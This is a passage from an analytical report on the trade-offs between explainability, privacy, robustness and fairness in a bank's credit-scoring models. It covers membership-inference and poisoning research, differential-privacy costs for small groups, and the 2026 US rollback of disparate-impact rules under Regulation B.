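If the attributions vary less than a set threshold, the attacker guesses that the person was in the training data. This works because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples. Far from the boundary, small changes to any input barely affect the output, so all the gradients are close to zero. Near the boundary, some inputs affect the output strongly, so the attributions vary more.

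Gradient explanations leaked a significant amount of information in these tests. But on artificial data with few inputs, the variance of an explanation was unrelated to whether the record was in the training data. The relationship strengthened as the researchers added inputs, then weakened once there were too many for the model to learn. A loan model with three inputs would therefore probably leak little this way, while one with hundreds might leak much more.

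Later results vary widely. Oksuz and colleagues report an attack that used the distance from each person's record to its counterfactual. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records, the attack in its strongest setting identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An attacker who tested 1,000 past borrowers and 1,000 strangers would flag about 51 borrowers and 10 strangers, so about five in six of the people flagged would be past borrowers. On some other datasets, the same method performed about as well as guessing.

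*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had reported. Part of such an increase can come from a better attack rather than from the explanations. When Liu and colleagues removed the explanations from their earlier attack, it still did much better than older methods.

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, note that outliers and members of minority groups whose records are hard to generalise from face a higher risk than the majority. If the bank has lent to only one retired opera singer, its model may have learned her outcome individually, whereas a typical office worker's record is one of thousands. An attack's average success rate can hide this higher risk, so the bank should also measure the rate for small groups.

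The risk is especially clear when the explanation consists of real training records, such as those of the past borrowers who most influenced a decision. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire dataset from such explanations when the data had many inputs. A bank that wants to show examples should therefore use fictional borrowers instead of real ones.

An explanation can also reveal the data of the applicant who receives it. Suppose someone finds her letter and sees that income contributed −0.6 to her score. If they know that the model's weight is 0.03 per $1,000 of income and the average income is $60,000, they can work out that she earns $40,000. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that exact SHAP values from a linear model always allow this, and a study that reconstructed private inputs from explanations by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Her record need not have been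 in the training data, so protecting that data doesn't prevent the leak, and the bank has to protect the letter itself.

### The cost of private explanations

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a result, so it can protect the training data. If the bank trains its model with this guarantee, the guarantee also covers any explanation the bank calculates from the model alone. It doesn't cover the applicant's own details or other records used to produce the explanation, such as the reference group for SHAP.

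The bank can instead add noise to the explanations. Ferry and colleagues' 2025 survey describes experiments on tables, text and images in which explanations became less accurate as the privacy guarantee became stricter. Some explanations need little noise because no single record affects them much, but others need so much that they may be useless. For example, an attribution of −0.2 for missed payments would often come out positive if the typical noise were 0.3.

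Protecting privacy has a different drawback for counterfactuals, which may recommend larger changes than necessary. One method adds noise to the model's weights and then recommends changes large enough that the decision would probably also change under the original weights. These changes grow as privacy gets stricter. To protect other people's records, the bank might tell an applicant to pay off $15,000 of debt when $10,000 would have been enough.

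In tests by Ben Hmida and colleagues, limiting extreme attributions, hiding some of them, and adding calibrated noise reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. These tests covered membership inference on images, so they don't show that the measures would protect a bank's tables or prevent copying. In another study, slightly altering the explanations changed the accuracy of a copying attack by less than one percentage point. Noise also protects less if the bank draws it afresh for every request, because an attacker can make the noise ten times smaller by averaging 100 answers.

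Shokri and colleagues found that explanations based on many altered copies of an input resisted membership inference better than gradient-based explanations did. They attribute this to the copies being unrealistic, which also makes the explanations less faithful to how the model treats real people.

### Small trees leak little but are easy to fool

An interpretable model that the bank publishes doesn't need to be copied, but it may still reveal training data or be easy to deceive. Hsu and colleagues, in their paper on the robustness and privacy of Rashomon sets, proved that the information a decision tree contains about its training data is at most on the order of

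number of leaves × log(number of features)

A decision tree with four leaves has three splits. If each split uses one of 30 yes-or-no features, there are about two million such trees, so knowing which one the bank uses provides at most 21 bits of information. Records of those 30 features for 10,000 borrowers would contain 300,000 bits.

But this bound limits only the total leakage, and even one bit can reveal whether a particular person defaulted. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study by Naretto and colleagues in which membership inference worked better on interpretable models, including decision trees, than on black boxes. The two results are compatible because a large tree can fit individual records closely, and the bound allows much more leakage for such a tree. A bank should therefore keep its tree small and make sure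 that no leaf contains only a few borrowers. Publishing a random forest is much riskier. Ferry and colleagues report that attackers can sometimes recover a forest's entire training data from the structure of its trees.

Small models can be very easy to fool. Hsu and colleagues proved this for short rule lists with yes-or-no features. Take this list:

- If the applicant has missed a payment, refuse.
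- Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady job, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose 40% of past applicants repaid and had never missed a payment. The theorem implies that an attacker who can change one feature in each record can raise the list's error rate by at least 40 percentage points. For example, the attacker can get a good borrower's loan refused by adding a missed payment to their record. If the rules combine several conditions, the attacker may have to change more features, and even more if several such rules come before the first approval.

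Hsu and colleagues attacked small decision trees trained on COMPAS, credit-card default and FICO data by changing one feature in each record. Every tree lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy except one trained on the credit-card data, which the attack didn't affect.

These figures describe a worst case because they assume the attacker could alter every record, whereas a bank can verify many of its inputs. The calculation also counts any changed decision as an error, although someone who really has missed a payment may be a worse risk. The theorem shows that the bank can't rely on a short rule list unless it can trust the few facts the list uses, but it doesn't show that black boxes are harder to fool.

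### Switching to another model

If an attacker finds a weakness in one model, the bank could switch to another in the Rashomon set, the collection of models with nearly the best accuracy. Hsu and colleagues found about 850,000 small trees in this set for COMPAS, using a tolerance of 0.01.

Switching works only if the new model makes different decisions. If the old tree gets 70% of the altered applications wrong, a replacement that disagrees with it on 5% of them still gets at least 65% wrong, while one that disagrees on half could get as few as 20% wrong. In the experiments, trees that differed more from the attacked tree generally did better, with a correlation above 0.7 on four of six datasets.

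A model that replaces an attacked one may still have much of the same weakness. In a test with ten image classifiers that all had about 97% accuracy, an attack reduced the targeted model's accuracy to 44%. The other models averaged 62% on the same altered images. Switching to one of them would recover about 18 points on average, but accuracy would still be about 35 points below normal.

A varied Rashomon set has a disadvantage if the bank discloses several of its models. Someone who averages their predictions gets a better estimate of the chance of repayment for each kind of applicant. If the bank releases m of its N models at random, the error due to which models it happened to pick shrinks to

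(N − m) / ((N − 1) × m)

of its size for a single model, measured as squared error. Releasing 10 models out of 1,000 removes about 90% of it. Any error that the models share remains.

Learning how a kind of applicant behaves is different from learning that a particular person was in the data. Hsu and colleagues also proved that when K of n records change, every model stays in the set if the tolerance rises by 2K/n. For a bank with 10,000 borrowers, changing one record requires an increase of 0.0002. The set as a whole therefore reveals very little about whether any one borrower was in the data.

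In a direct test, an attacker tried to reconstruct training records from up to 200 released trees. The attacker recovered more data as more trees were released, and more from varied trees than from trees close to the best one. Individually, the smallest trees leaked less than the largest, but they leaked more once the attacker had enough of them.

They then compared this leakage with the accuracy of the best released tree under attack. On COMPAS, accuracy rose about two points for each point of reconstruction error the operator gave up, and on the FICO credit data it rose about one. But these models had only 100 training records, so changing one record requires a tolerance increase of 0.02, as large as the tolerance in the experiment. The leakage is probably much smaller for a bank with tens of thousands of borrowers.

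Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a varied set of models internally and disclosing only a few. This is sensible, but a bank that rotates its models in public may still disclose them, because attackers can sometimes copy each decision tree from its counterfactual explanations.

### When readability and security support each other

Making a model harder to fool can also make it easier to read. An attacker who can change each input feature by up to δ can lower a linear model's margin by up to δ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against this worst case therefore penalises large weights and tends to set the least useful ones to zero, which leaves a shorter formula. For image classifiers, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that training on altered images made gradients follow recognisable features such as edges, while the gradients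 of ordinary classifiers looked like noise.

A small tree can also be robust if the data separate cleanly. Suppose everyone who owed less than $10,000 repaid, everyone who owed more than $20,000 defaulted, and nobody was in between. A tree with a single split at $15,000 would be easy to read, and an applicant would have to misstate their debt by more than $5,000 to change its prediction. In real loan records, people who repaid and people who defaulted overlap far more, and Hsu and colleagues note that single rule lists and linear models need strong assumptions about the data to be robust.

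Explanations help defenders find faults too. If someone has planted a backdoor that approves applicants with a certain job title, the bank's staff could see an unexplained bonus for that title in a readable formula, but they might never find it among several hundred decision trees. Ferry and colleagues describe similar uses in cybersecurity, where explanations can show that an intrusion detector has learned noise. But attackers also use these tools. In one study of malware detectors, attackers used Shapley values to choose which features to manipulate when poisoning the training data.

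The bank's staff can look for faults and correct them before the model is in use, while an attacker has to find one they missed. This is a reason to give staff and auditors detailed explanations, even if the bank sends customers much less.

### Whether secrecy protects a model

Milli and colleagues list three reasons for keeping a model secret: its commercial value, the risk that people will game it, and the information it may leak about its training data. Security engineers are wary of depending on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key.

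The attacks in this section support that caution. A model's answers gradually reveal how it works, and a bank can't easily tell when someone has finished copying the model. Secrecy also stops applicants and outside researchers from reporting errors.

But the comparison with ciphers is imperfect. Changing the key makes a stolen one useless, whereas a new loan model will often resemble the old one because it has to be trained on much the same facts about who repays. Switching between models in a Rashomon set is the closest equivalent to changing the key, and the image experiment suggests that it gives only partial protection.

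The bank can therefore reasonably keep the rule secret to delay attackers, but it should assume that they will eventually learn it. The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection, where a criminal who learns that the system looks for new email addresses can use an old one. The case is weaker for a credit score based on verified income and repayment history, which are hard to fake even for someone who knows the rule.

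### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant who learns the rule may change her behaviour, which can be good or bad for the bank. Suppose she earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed one payment. The loan formula gives her a 71% chance of repayment. If she owed $10,000 less, it would give her 80%, enough for approval.

She could pay off the $10,000 from her savings. Her monthly payments would fall, and she might become more likely to repay. Or she could move the debt to her brother's name until the loan comes through and then take it back. The formula would give her the same score in both cases, but in the second her true chance of repaying would still be 71%. If 100 people like her did this, the bank would expect about 80 to repay, but only about 71 would. Moving the debt is gaming, which means changing the input without changing what the bank is trying to predict.

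The bank can't tell the two apart from the formula or its explanations, which show how debt affects the score, not how it affects repayment. Even an honest change may improve repayment less than the formula predicts. People with low debts may repay more often partly because they are careful with money, and paying off a debt once doesn't make someone careful. The bank can check by following borrowers whose debts fell shortly before they applied. If these borrowers default more often than people who had owed the same low amount for years, the score overstates the benefit of the change.

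Keeping the rule secret discourages both gaming and real improvement. An applicant who doesn't know that debt matters can't game the score, but she also has less reason to pay off the debt. The bank could make gaming harder by using her average debt over the past year, or by checking whether someone else has recently taken over one of her loans. It could then tell applicants that reducing their debt would help.

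## How security measures and fairness measures affect each other

Suppose the bank publishes how many applicants it approved in each group and protects the counts with differential privacy. At ε = 0.1, the standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to every count. That is 0.14% of a group of 10,000 but 28% of a group of 50. If the bank approved 30 people in the smaller group, the published count could easily be 16 or 44, which would mean an approval rate of 32% or 88%. The privacy guarantee is the same for both groups, but the smaller group's published approval rate is too imprecise to be useful for assessing fairness.

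Noise added to protect privacy can benefit small groups. Ferry and colleagues describe research on protected US census data in which small school districts often received too much money for disadvantaged children and larger ones too little. One cause is that agencies don't publish negative counts. If they replace these with zero, some of the downward errors disappear while the upward ones remain, so at ε = 0.1 a district with 3 eligible children would be recorded as having 6.7 on average. In a district with 1,000 eligible children, the errors cancel out on average, so its count isn't inflated and it loses part of its share of a fixed budget to smaller districts.

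### Accuracy gaps in private training

Differentially private training limits how much each record can adjust the model, then adds noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that this can lower accuracy much more for rare groups than for common ones. They trained a network to read handwritten digits after removing all but 500 of the 5,851 eights. Compared with ordinary training, private training (ε = 6.23) lowered accuracy from 97% to 77% on eights and from 99% to 98% on twos.

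The program adjusted the model after each batch of 256 examples, and a typical batch contained only two or three eights. Early in training, the average adjustment for eights was more than four times as large as for the common digits, because the model had more to learn about them. Clipping therefore removed more of the adjustment for eights, and because there were so few examples, the noise distorted what remained more than it did for the common digits. Clipping without noise reduced accuracy on eights only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise.

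How much accuracy a group loses under differential privacy depends on more than the group's size. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that a model trained on nature photographs with differential privacy still recognised reptiles well, although reptiles were relatively rare in the data. Later studies found that even an overrepresented group can lose more accuracy than others if its data is more complex.

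De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that much of the problem came from reusing training settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for non-private models. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. With reused settings, private training reduced overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. It widened the gap in approval rates on only two of the five datasets where that measure applied. A bank that checks a private model on one fairness measure therefore can't assume the others are unaffected.

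Choosing settings specifically for private training improved overall accuracy on every dataset. It narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but removed the harm caused by private training on only one. Trying many settings on the same records also leaks some information about them, which a bank would have to count towards its privacy loss. Demelius and colleagues also tested a training method designed to reduce the accuracy gap. It seldom made things worse but didn't reliably help.

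Pretraining a model on similar images may help more than choosing better settings. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to find disease in 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. Some models had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, and others on a separate collection of chest X-rays. At ε ≤ 1, the average AUC of the models pretrained on photographs fell from 84.6 to 66.8, where guessing scores 50. The average for the models pretrained on X-rays fell only from 87.1 to 82.1, and they also did best for the demographic subgroup with the lowest performance.

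Pretraining on a separate collection works because a model that has already learned the general features of X-rays has less to learn from the protected records. But the separate collection also came from patients, and ordinary pretraining doesn't protect their privacy. When the researchers made pretraining private too, the average AUC was 77.2. A bank might avoid this problem by starting from a tabular foundation model trained on artificial tables, but the X-ray results don't show how well that would work.

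### Why nobody can guarantee both exactly

Ferry and colleagues explain a proof that no useful training method can guarantee both differential privacy and group fairness. The method must satisfy ε-differential privacy without exceptions, and it must always return a model that is fair on the training data, whatever that data is. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a model that the method might return for the bank's records. If someone changes one record, the probability of getting this model can fall by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can't become zero.
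2. By changing one record after another, someone could turn the bank's records into any other dataset. The method might therefore return this model for every dataset.
3. Unless the model gives everyone the same decision, it is unfair on some dataset. Suppose it approves only people who have never missed a payment. It would violate equal opportunity on records in which every good borrower in group A has a clean record and every good borrower in group B has missed a payment.
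4. The fairness guarantee forbids the method from returning the model for that dataset. By step 2, it can then never return the model at all.

The only models left approve everyone or refuse everyone.

The proof depends heavily on requiring the method to be fair every time. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, the probability in step 2 could shrink by a factor of e^1000. The bank would then never see that model in practice, but it would still be a possible violation under the proof. Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't avoid the problem if the method must achieve it every time, but a method can succeed if it only has to be approximately fair with high probability.

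One such method scores every candidate model on its errors and unfairness, then picks one at random, with better-scoring models much more likely to be chosen. Scoring every candidate takes too long for most kinds of model but might be feasible for very small decision trees. Small groups are again difficult because one record can change an approval rate by two percentage points in a group of 50, but by only 0.01 points in a group of 10,000. The choice must therefore be more random to hide any one person's record in the small group.

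*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) lists results for models trained at ε = 0.1. The gap in these results is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive favourable predictions.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary | 84.1% | 0.131 |
| Neural network, private | 84.0% | 0.136 |
| Neural network, private and fair | 83.0% | 0.048 |
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 83.8% | 0.158 |
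| Logistic regression, private | 62.6% | 0.088 |
| Logistic regression, private and fair | 74.9% | 0.003 |

The neural network lost about one percentage point of accuracy when it was made private and its fairness gap was greatly reduced, while the logistic regression lost nine. But the logistic regression that was only private was even less accurate than the one that was both private and fair, and its accuracy varied by about 15 points between runs. The choice of private training method clearly matters a great deal, so these figures don't measure an unavoidable loss of accuracy.

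Ferry and colleagues also cite a bound on how much fairness a model can lose because of privacy, which is inversely proportional to the size of the training set.

### Defences against evasion and attacks on fairness

Defending a model against altered inputs can widen the gap between groups, even without any privacy noise. Suppose the bank approves everyone with more than $5,000 in savings, then discovers that some applicants borrow up to $2,000 from a friend for the day they apply. Raising the threshold to $7,000 would stop this, but the bank would also refuse honest applicants with savings between $5,000 and $7,000. If 5% of the good borrowers in group A and 20% of those in group B are in that range, the true-positive rate falls by 5 percentage points for group A and 20 for group B.

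Adversarial training can have the same effect, because it makes the model leave a safety margin around its training examples. Groups with many members near the decision boundary tend to lose the most accuracy. In image recognition, these are often classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs. The bank should therefore compare error rates by group before and after adding a defence, on both honest and altered applications.

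Fairness measures can create an opportunity for evasion. If the bank uses a lower approval threshold for group B, applicants in group A have a reason to misstate their group.

Attackers can also use poisoning to make a model less fair, without much effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose 40 of the bank's 50 past borrowers in a small group repaid. An attacker who adds ten false defaults lowers the group's recorded repayment rate from 80% to 67%. In a group of 10,000 with the same rate, the same ten records would lower it only to 79.9%. The result of the bank's usual accuracy test would hardly change, because so few applicants belong to the small group. The attacker might want to exclude the group, or to make the bank fail a fairness audit. A fairness method that gives the group's records more weight would also give more weight to the false ones.

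### How fairness can expose people

Fairness measures can make it easier to work out whose records were in the training data, which is called membership inference. In 2021, Chang and Shokri found that fairness constraints increased this risk, especially for the disadvantaged groups the constraints were meant to help. The more unfair the original model was, the more unequal the risk became.

Requiring a model to fit a small group as well as a large one gives each of the small group's records more influence on the predictions, which can make those records easier for an attacker to detect. Suppose nine borrowers in one leaf of a decision tree all repaid, so the tree predicts a 100% chance of repayment. Adding one borrower who defaulted lowers the prediction to 90%, a change an attacker could easily notice. In a leaf with 999 borrowers who repaid, the same record would lower it only to 99.9%.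 Without the fairness requirement, a model can fit the small group loosely, but it may then make more mistakes about that group.

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested whether fairness always has this drawback. They applied five fairness methods to six real datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records, and to an artificial one that followed Chang and Shokri's design. The artificial dataset had 2,500 records, with only about 50 in the smallest combination of group and outcome. The researchers ran three membership-inference attacks on each combination separately.

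Models consistently leaked more information about minority subgroups, but fairness methods did not always increase the leakage. One method that enforces fairness during training reduced the risk for some subgroups, while others shifted the risk from some subgroups to others. The results also depended on the type of model.

Suleymanov and colleagues suggest an explanation for the mixed results. In a simplified analysis, a person's record affects the model's prediction for that person in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the person's group. Reweighting multiplies this effect by the record's weight, which makes a record with extra weight easier to detect. But reweighting can also improve the model's predictions for the group, and a record that the model already predicts well has less effect on training. Either influence can be stronger, so reweighting can make records easier or harder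 to detect.

Differential privacy reliably reduced the risk in these tests, but accuracy for some underrepresented groups fell almost to the level of guessing. Its privacy guarantee also limits how unequal the risk can be between groups, though only very loosely at ε = 5. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a version of private training meant to even out the risk between groups.

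*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) examines whether groups should instead get equal benefits for the privacy they give up. Its criterion divides each group's rate of favourable decisions by a measure of how much the model overfits that group's records. This measure sets an upper limit on how well an attack can work. Suppose the bank approves 60% of each group, but the measure is 0.02 for group A and 0.04 for group B. The ratios are then 30 and 15. If the bank changed only one group's approval rate, it could equalize the ratios only by raising group B's rate to an impossible 120% or cutting group A's to 30%. The criterion and demographic parity can both hold only if the model overfits both groups equally. But the measure describes the worst case, so a difference between groups doesn't prove that attackers can exploit it.

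### Auditing without group data

To measure or correct a gap, the bank needs to know who belongs to each group, but privacy or anti-discrimination law may stop it from collecting or using that information. In 2019, Apple Card users complained that women got much lower credit limits than men with similar or worse finances. The algorithm didn't use gender, which Ferry and colleagues say made it harder to check for bias and correct it.

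One workaround is to encrypt the group data with methods that let a bank train a fair model or calculate an approval gap without seeing any applicant's group. These methods protect only the calculation, so someone may still be able to infer private facts from the result.

Even a statement that a model is fair can help an attacker infer which group people belong to. Suppose an attacker knows that a dataset has ten people, five in each group, and knows which six the model approved. There are 252 ways to assign the people to the groups. If the attacker also learns that approval rates were exactly equal, three of the approved people must belong to each group, which leaves 120 ways. Ferry and colleagues cite attacks that use fairness information in a similar way to reconstruct the sensitive attributes of people in training data.

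Another workaround is for applicants to randomise their answers before sending them. At ε = 1, each person would have a 73% chance of reporting their real group and a 27% chance of reporting the other. Nobody can be sure which group a particular person belongs to, but the bank knows the average error rate.

Suppose the bank approves 76% of group A and 55% of group B, and the groups are the same size. It approves about 70% of people who report group A and about 61% of those who report group B. The ratio of these reported rates is 0.86, so the bank would seem to pass the four-fifths test, although the true ratio is 0.72. The bank can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.46, which restores the gap of 21 percentage points on average. But the correction also more than doubles the random error. The corrected gap would typically be off by about 5 points with 1,000 people in each group,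 and by about 20 with 50 in each group.

The bank needs the same correction when it trains a model. Mozannar and colleagues first train the model to be fair between the reported groups, then adjust its decisions so that it is probably fair between the real groups. In their tests, the second step greatly reduced unfairness when the privacy guarantee was strong.

The bank could also guess each applicant's group from their surname and address. Random mistakes would hide part of the gap, as randomised answers do, but mistakes based on addresses aren't random and can exaggerate it. For example, the bank that lends only in the north of a city approves 80% of group A and 30% of group B as a result. If it guesses that everyone in the north belongs to group A and everyone in the south to group B, it will measure approval rates of 100% and 0%. The bank can't tell whether its guesses exaggerate or hide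 the gap unless it knows the real group of at least some applicants.

### Whether the conflicts are inherent

Some of these conflicts depend on how people turn values into mathematics. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) distinguishes values such as privacy and fairness from the technical definitions that stand in for them. The proof about differential privacy and equal opportunity, for instance, concerns two such definitions, so a bank may still be able to respect its customers' privacy and treat them fairly, perhaps by collecting less data or having loan officers review more cases from small groups.

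Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the technical goals conflict because each requires a model to stay the same under a different change. Privacy requires that the model barely change when one person's record is added or removed. Fairness requires stable decisions when someone's group changes, and robustness requires stable performance when conditions change. Explainability requires the output to respond to relevant changes in the input but not to irrelevant ones. Training for accuracy rewards the model for using any pattern in the data, including ones that the other goals rule out.

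They think causal knowledge can ease these conflicts by showing which patterns a model should keep. Their example uses artificial data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days. In the data, age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate basis for prediction. Age also affects insurance type, which they treat as an unfair proxy, and has a direct effect that they also count as unfair. Hospitals differ in their policies, which affect readmission, and in a measurement quirk that doesn't. The quirk averaged about 0 and 1.5 in the two hospitals used for training and 3 in a third, reserved for testing robustness.

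They compared five methods, repeating each with five random seeds:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses every pattern that helps prediction | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy | Adds noise to all inputs | Large loss of accuracy, and attackers could still infer insurance type |
| Fairness | Drops age and penalises predictions that depend on it | Much fairer, but clearly less accurate |
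| Partial causal knowledge | Varies insurance type in the training data and adds four artificial hospitals | Best on robustness |
| Full causal graph | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The simulation shows that the goals don't always conflict, but its design strongly favours the causal model. Unfairness and the privacy attack both depend on insurance type, so removing that one input improves both scores. The explainability score measures how much of the model's behaviour comes from approved inputs, and the causal model uses only approved inputs. It also receives the hospital as an input, while the other methods have to infer it from the measurement quirk. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that they tested only one set of invented relationships.

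They also measured privacy only by whether an attacker could infer someone's insurance type. Membership inference, the attack behind most of the conflicts involving small groups, might have produced a different ranking. Causal knowledge may reduce how much noise a model needs, but a group of 50 would still be small. At ε = 0.1, a group needs about 1,400 members before the noise in a count falls to 1% of the group's size.

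The main practical objection is that people seldom know the causal graph. A bank may not know whether postcode affects repayment, perhaps through local job losses, or only reflects where earlier lenders did business. If the bank gets the graph wrong, it may remove a legitimate signal or keep an unfair one. Even a correct graph wouldn't settle whether the bank should use a real cause of default that is more common in one group.

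Binkyte and colleagues reply that partial knowledge can still help, and the method that used it did best in the unfamiliar hospital. A bank could similarly train on records from several regions and favour patterns that hold in all of them. But if earlier lenders mistreated the same group in every region, that pattern would hold everywhere too, and the bank could mistake it for a causal one.

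## How law and supervision treat the four goals

A US bank that refuses a loan has to tell the applicant why. Until 21 July 2026, it also had to be able to justify any lending rule that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), imposed both duties. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, has removed the second duty and kept the first. A bank can now comply with Regulation B by giving accurate reasons for its refusals, however large the gap in refusal rates between groups.

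### Reasons for a refusal

A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just write that she fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. They must also describe factors the lender actually used. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it could write "income" without saying that $83,000 would have been enough.

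The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways for a bank that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The bank can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just qualified. The example here uses the applicant who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed two payments. The averages are invented, and the points come from the two-line loan formula.

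| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| Debt | −1.00 | −1.25 | −0.55 |
| Missed payments | −1.60 | −0.40 | −0.80 |

Missed payments are her first reason in both comparisons. Compared with all applicants, her second reason is income, where she is 0.60 points behind, and debt isn't a reason. Compared with those who just qualified, her second reason is debt, where she is 0.45 points behind, and income hardly matters. The bank may also use another method if it produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison. So the regulation leaves banks some of the freedom that makes SHAP values hard to interpret, but a bank can't choose an arbitrary comparison group to keep income out of its letters.

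Several hundred decision trees don't produce a list of points, so the bank would need a post-hoc method to find the reasons. The CFPB took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. A lender that can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal therefore can't lawfully rely on the model. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

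In a second circular, the bureau said that lenders using AI may not tick a reason from the checklist on its sample forms if that reason doesn't accurately describe why they refused someone (CFPB, 2023). For example, if a model penalised an applicant for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but they only interpreted the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes in the 2026 rule, none of which concerns refusal notices. The main point of the 2023 circular is also in the regulation's appendix, which says that ticking the closest available reason isn't enough if it isn't the lender's real one.

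The loss of the 2022 footnote matters more, because lenders now have no official statement about how accurate a post-hoc explanation must be or how to test it. The reasons a lender gives must still be true, but it could send plausible SHAP-based letters for years before anyone checked whether the explanations matched the model.

### The end of the effects test

The bank that lends only in the north of a city approves 80% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. Under the old Regulation B, someone could challenge this rule by showing its unequal effect, a claim known as disparate impact. The bank then had to show that the rule served a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet. The bank could lose if using income instead of address predicted repayment equally well and narrowed the gap in approvals.

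The CFPB published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed this "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact liability. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, as does designing or applying a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a protected group. The challenger would therefore have to prove why the bank chose the north of the city, and a table of approval rates can't establish that by itself.

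The rule also narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying, so a decision about where to open branches no longer counts as discouragement by itself. It bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition for joining special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders had set up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Banks therefore have less legal reason to look for gaps between groups and fewer ways to close them.

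The bureau's main argument is about how to read the statute. According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, the bureau relied on the fact that the Supreme Court has not held that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims. When the Court allowed them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on wording about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which concerns results. ECOA has no such phrase and simply forbids discriminating against an applicant on a protected basis.

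In Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, President Trump objected to disparate-impact liability on policy grounds, arguing that fear of lawsuits pushes businesses to consider race and balance their results. A lender could try to protect itself that way, for example by aiming for a target ratio. But the effects test always allowed unequal approval rates if the lender could justify them.

Opponents rely more on history. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) cites 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three earlier administrations. Regulation B had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an effects test. According to Husch Blackwell, the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

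On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over all three changes in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports the plaintiffs' argument that the rule reverses a longstanding ban on practices with discriminatory effects and no legitimate justification. They also argue that lending discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in AI-based products. NCLC represents the plaintiffs, so its account of the law is also one side's argument.

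The bureau has a serious argument from the wording of the statute, but courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the same wording for decades. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. That makes the new rule easier to challenge, but plaintiffs also can't win simply by pointing to the old rule.

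### What remains of disparate-impact law

The rule doesn't change other statutes. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and Cooley warns that lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under that act and state fair-lending laws. The bank in the north of the city would therefore face more legal risk on a home loan than on a car loan.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used an algorithm in its lending decisions. One disputed input was the average default rate of people who had attended the applicant's college. Race was not part of that input, but the attorney general alleged that using the rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

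Banks also have to consider that federal policy may change again. The lawyer Richard Andreano told Bank Director that banks realise some states will pursue them even if this administration doesn't, "and there will be another administration one day". He said banks are generally keeping their fair-lending policies. The time limit for most ECOA claims is five years, so a future administration could examine loans a bank refuses today. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That defence doesn't apply to claims under state law.

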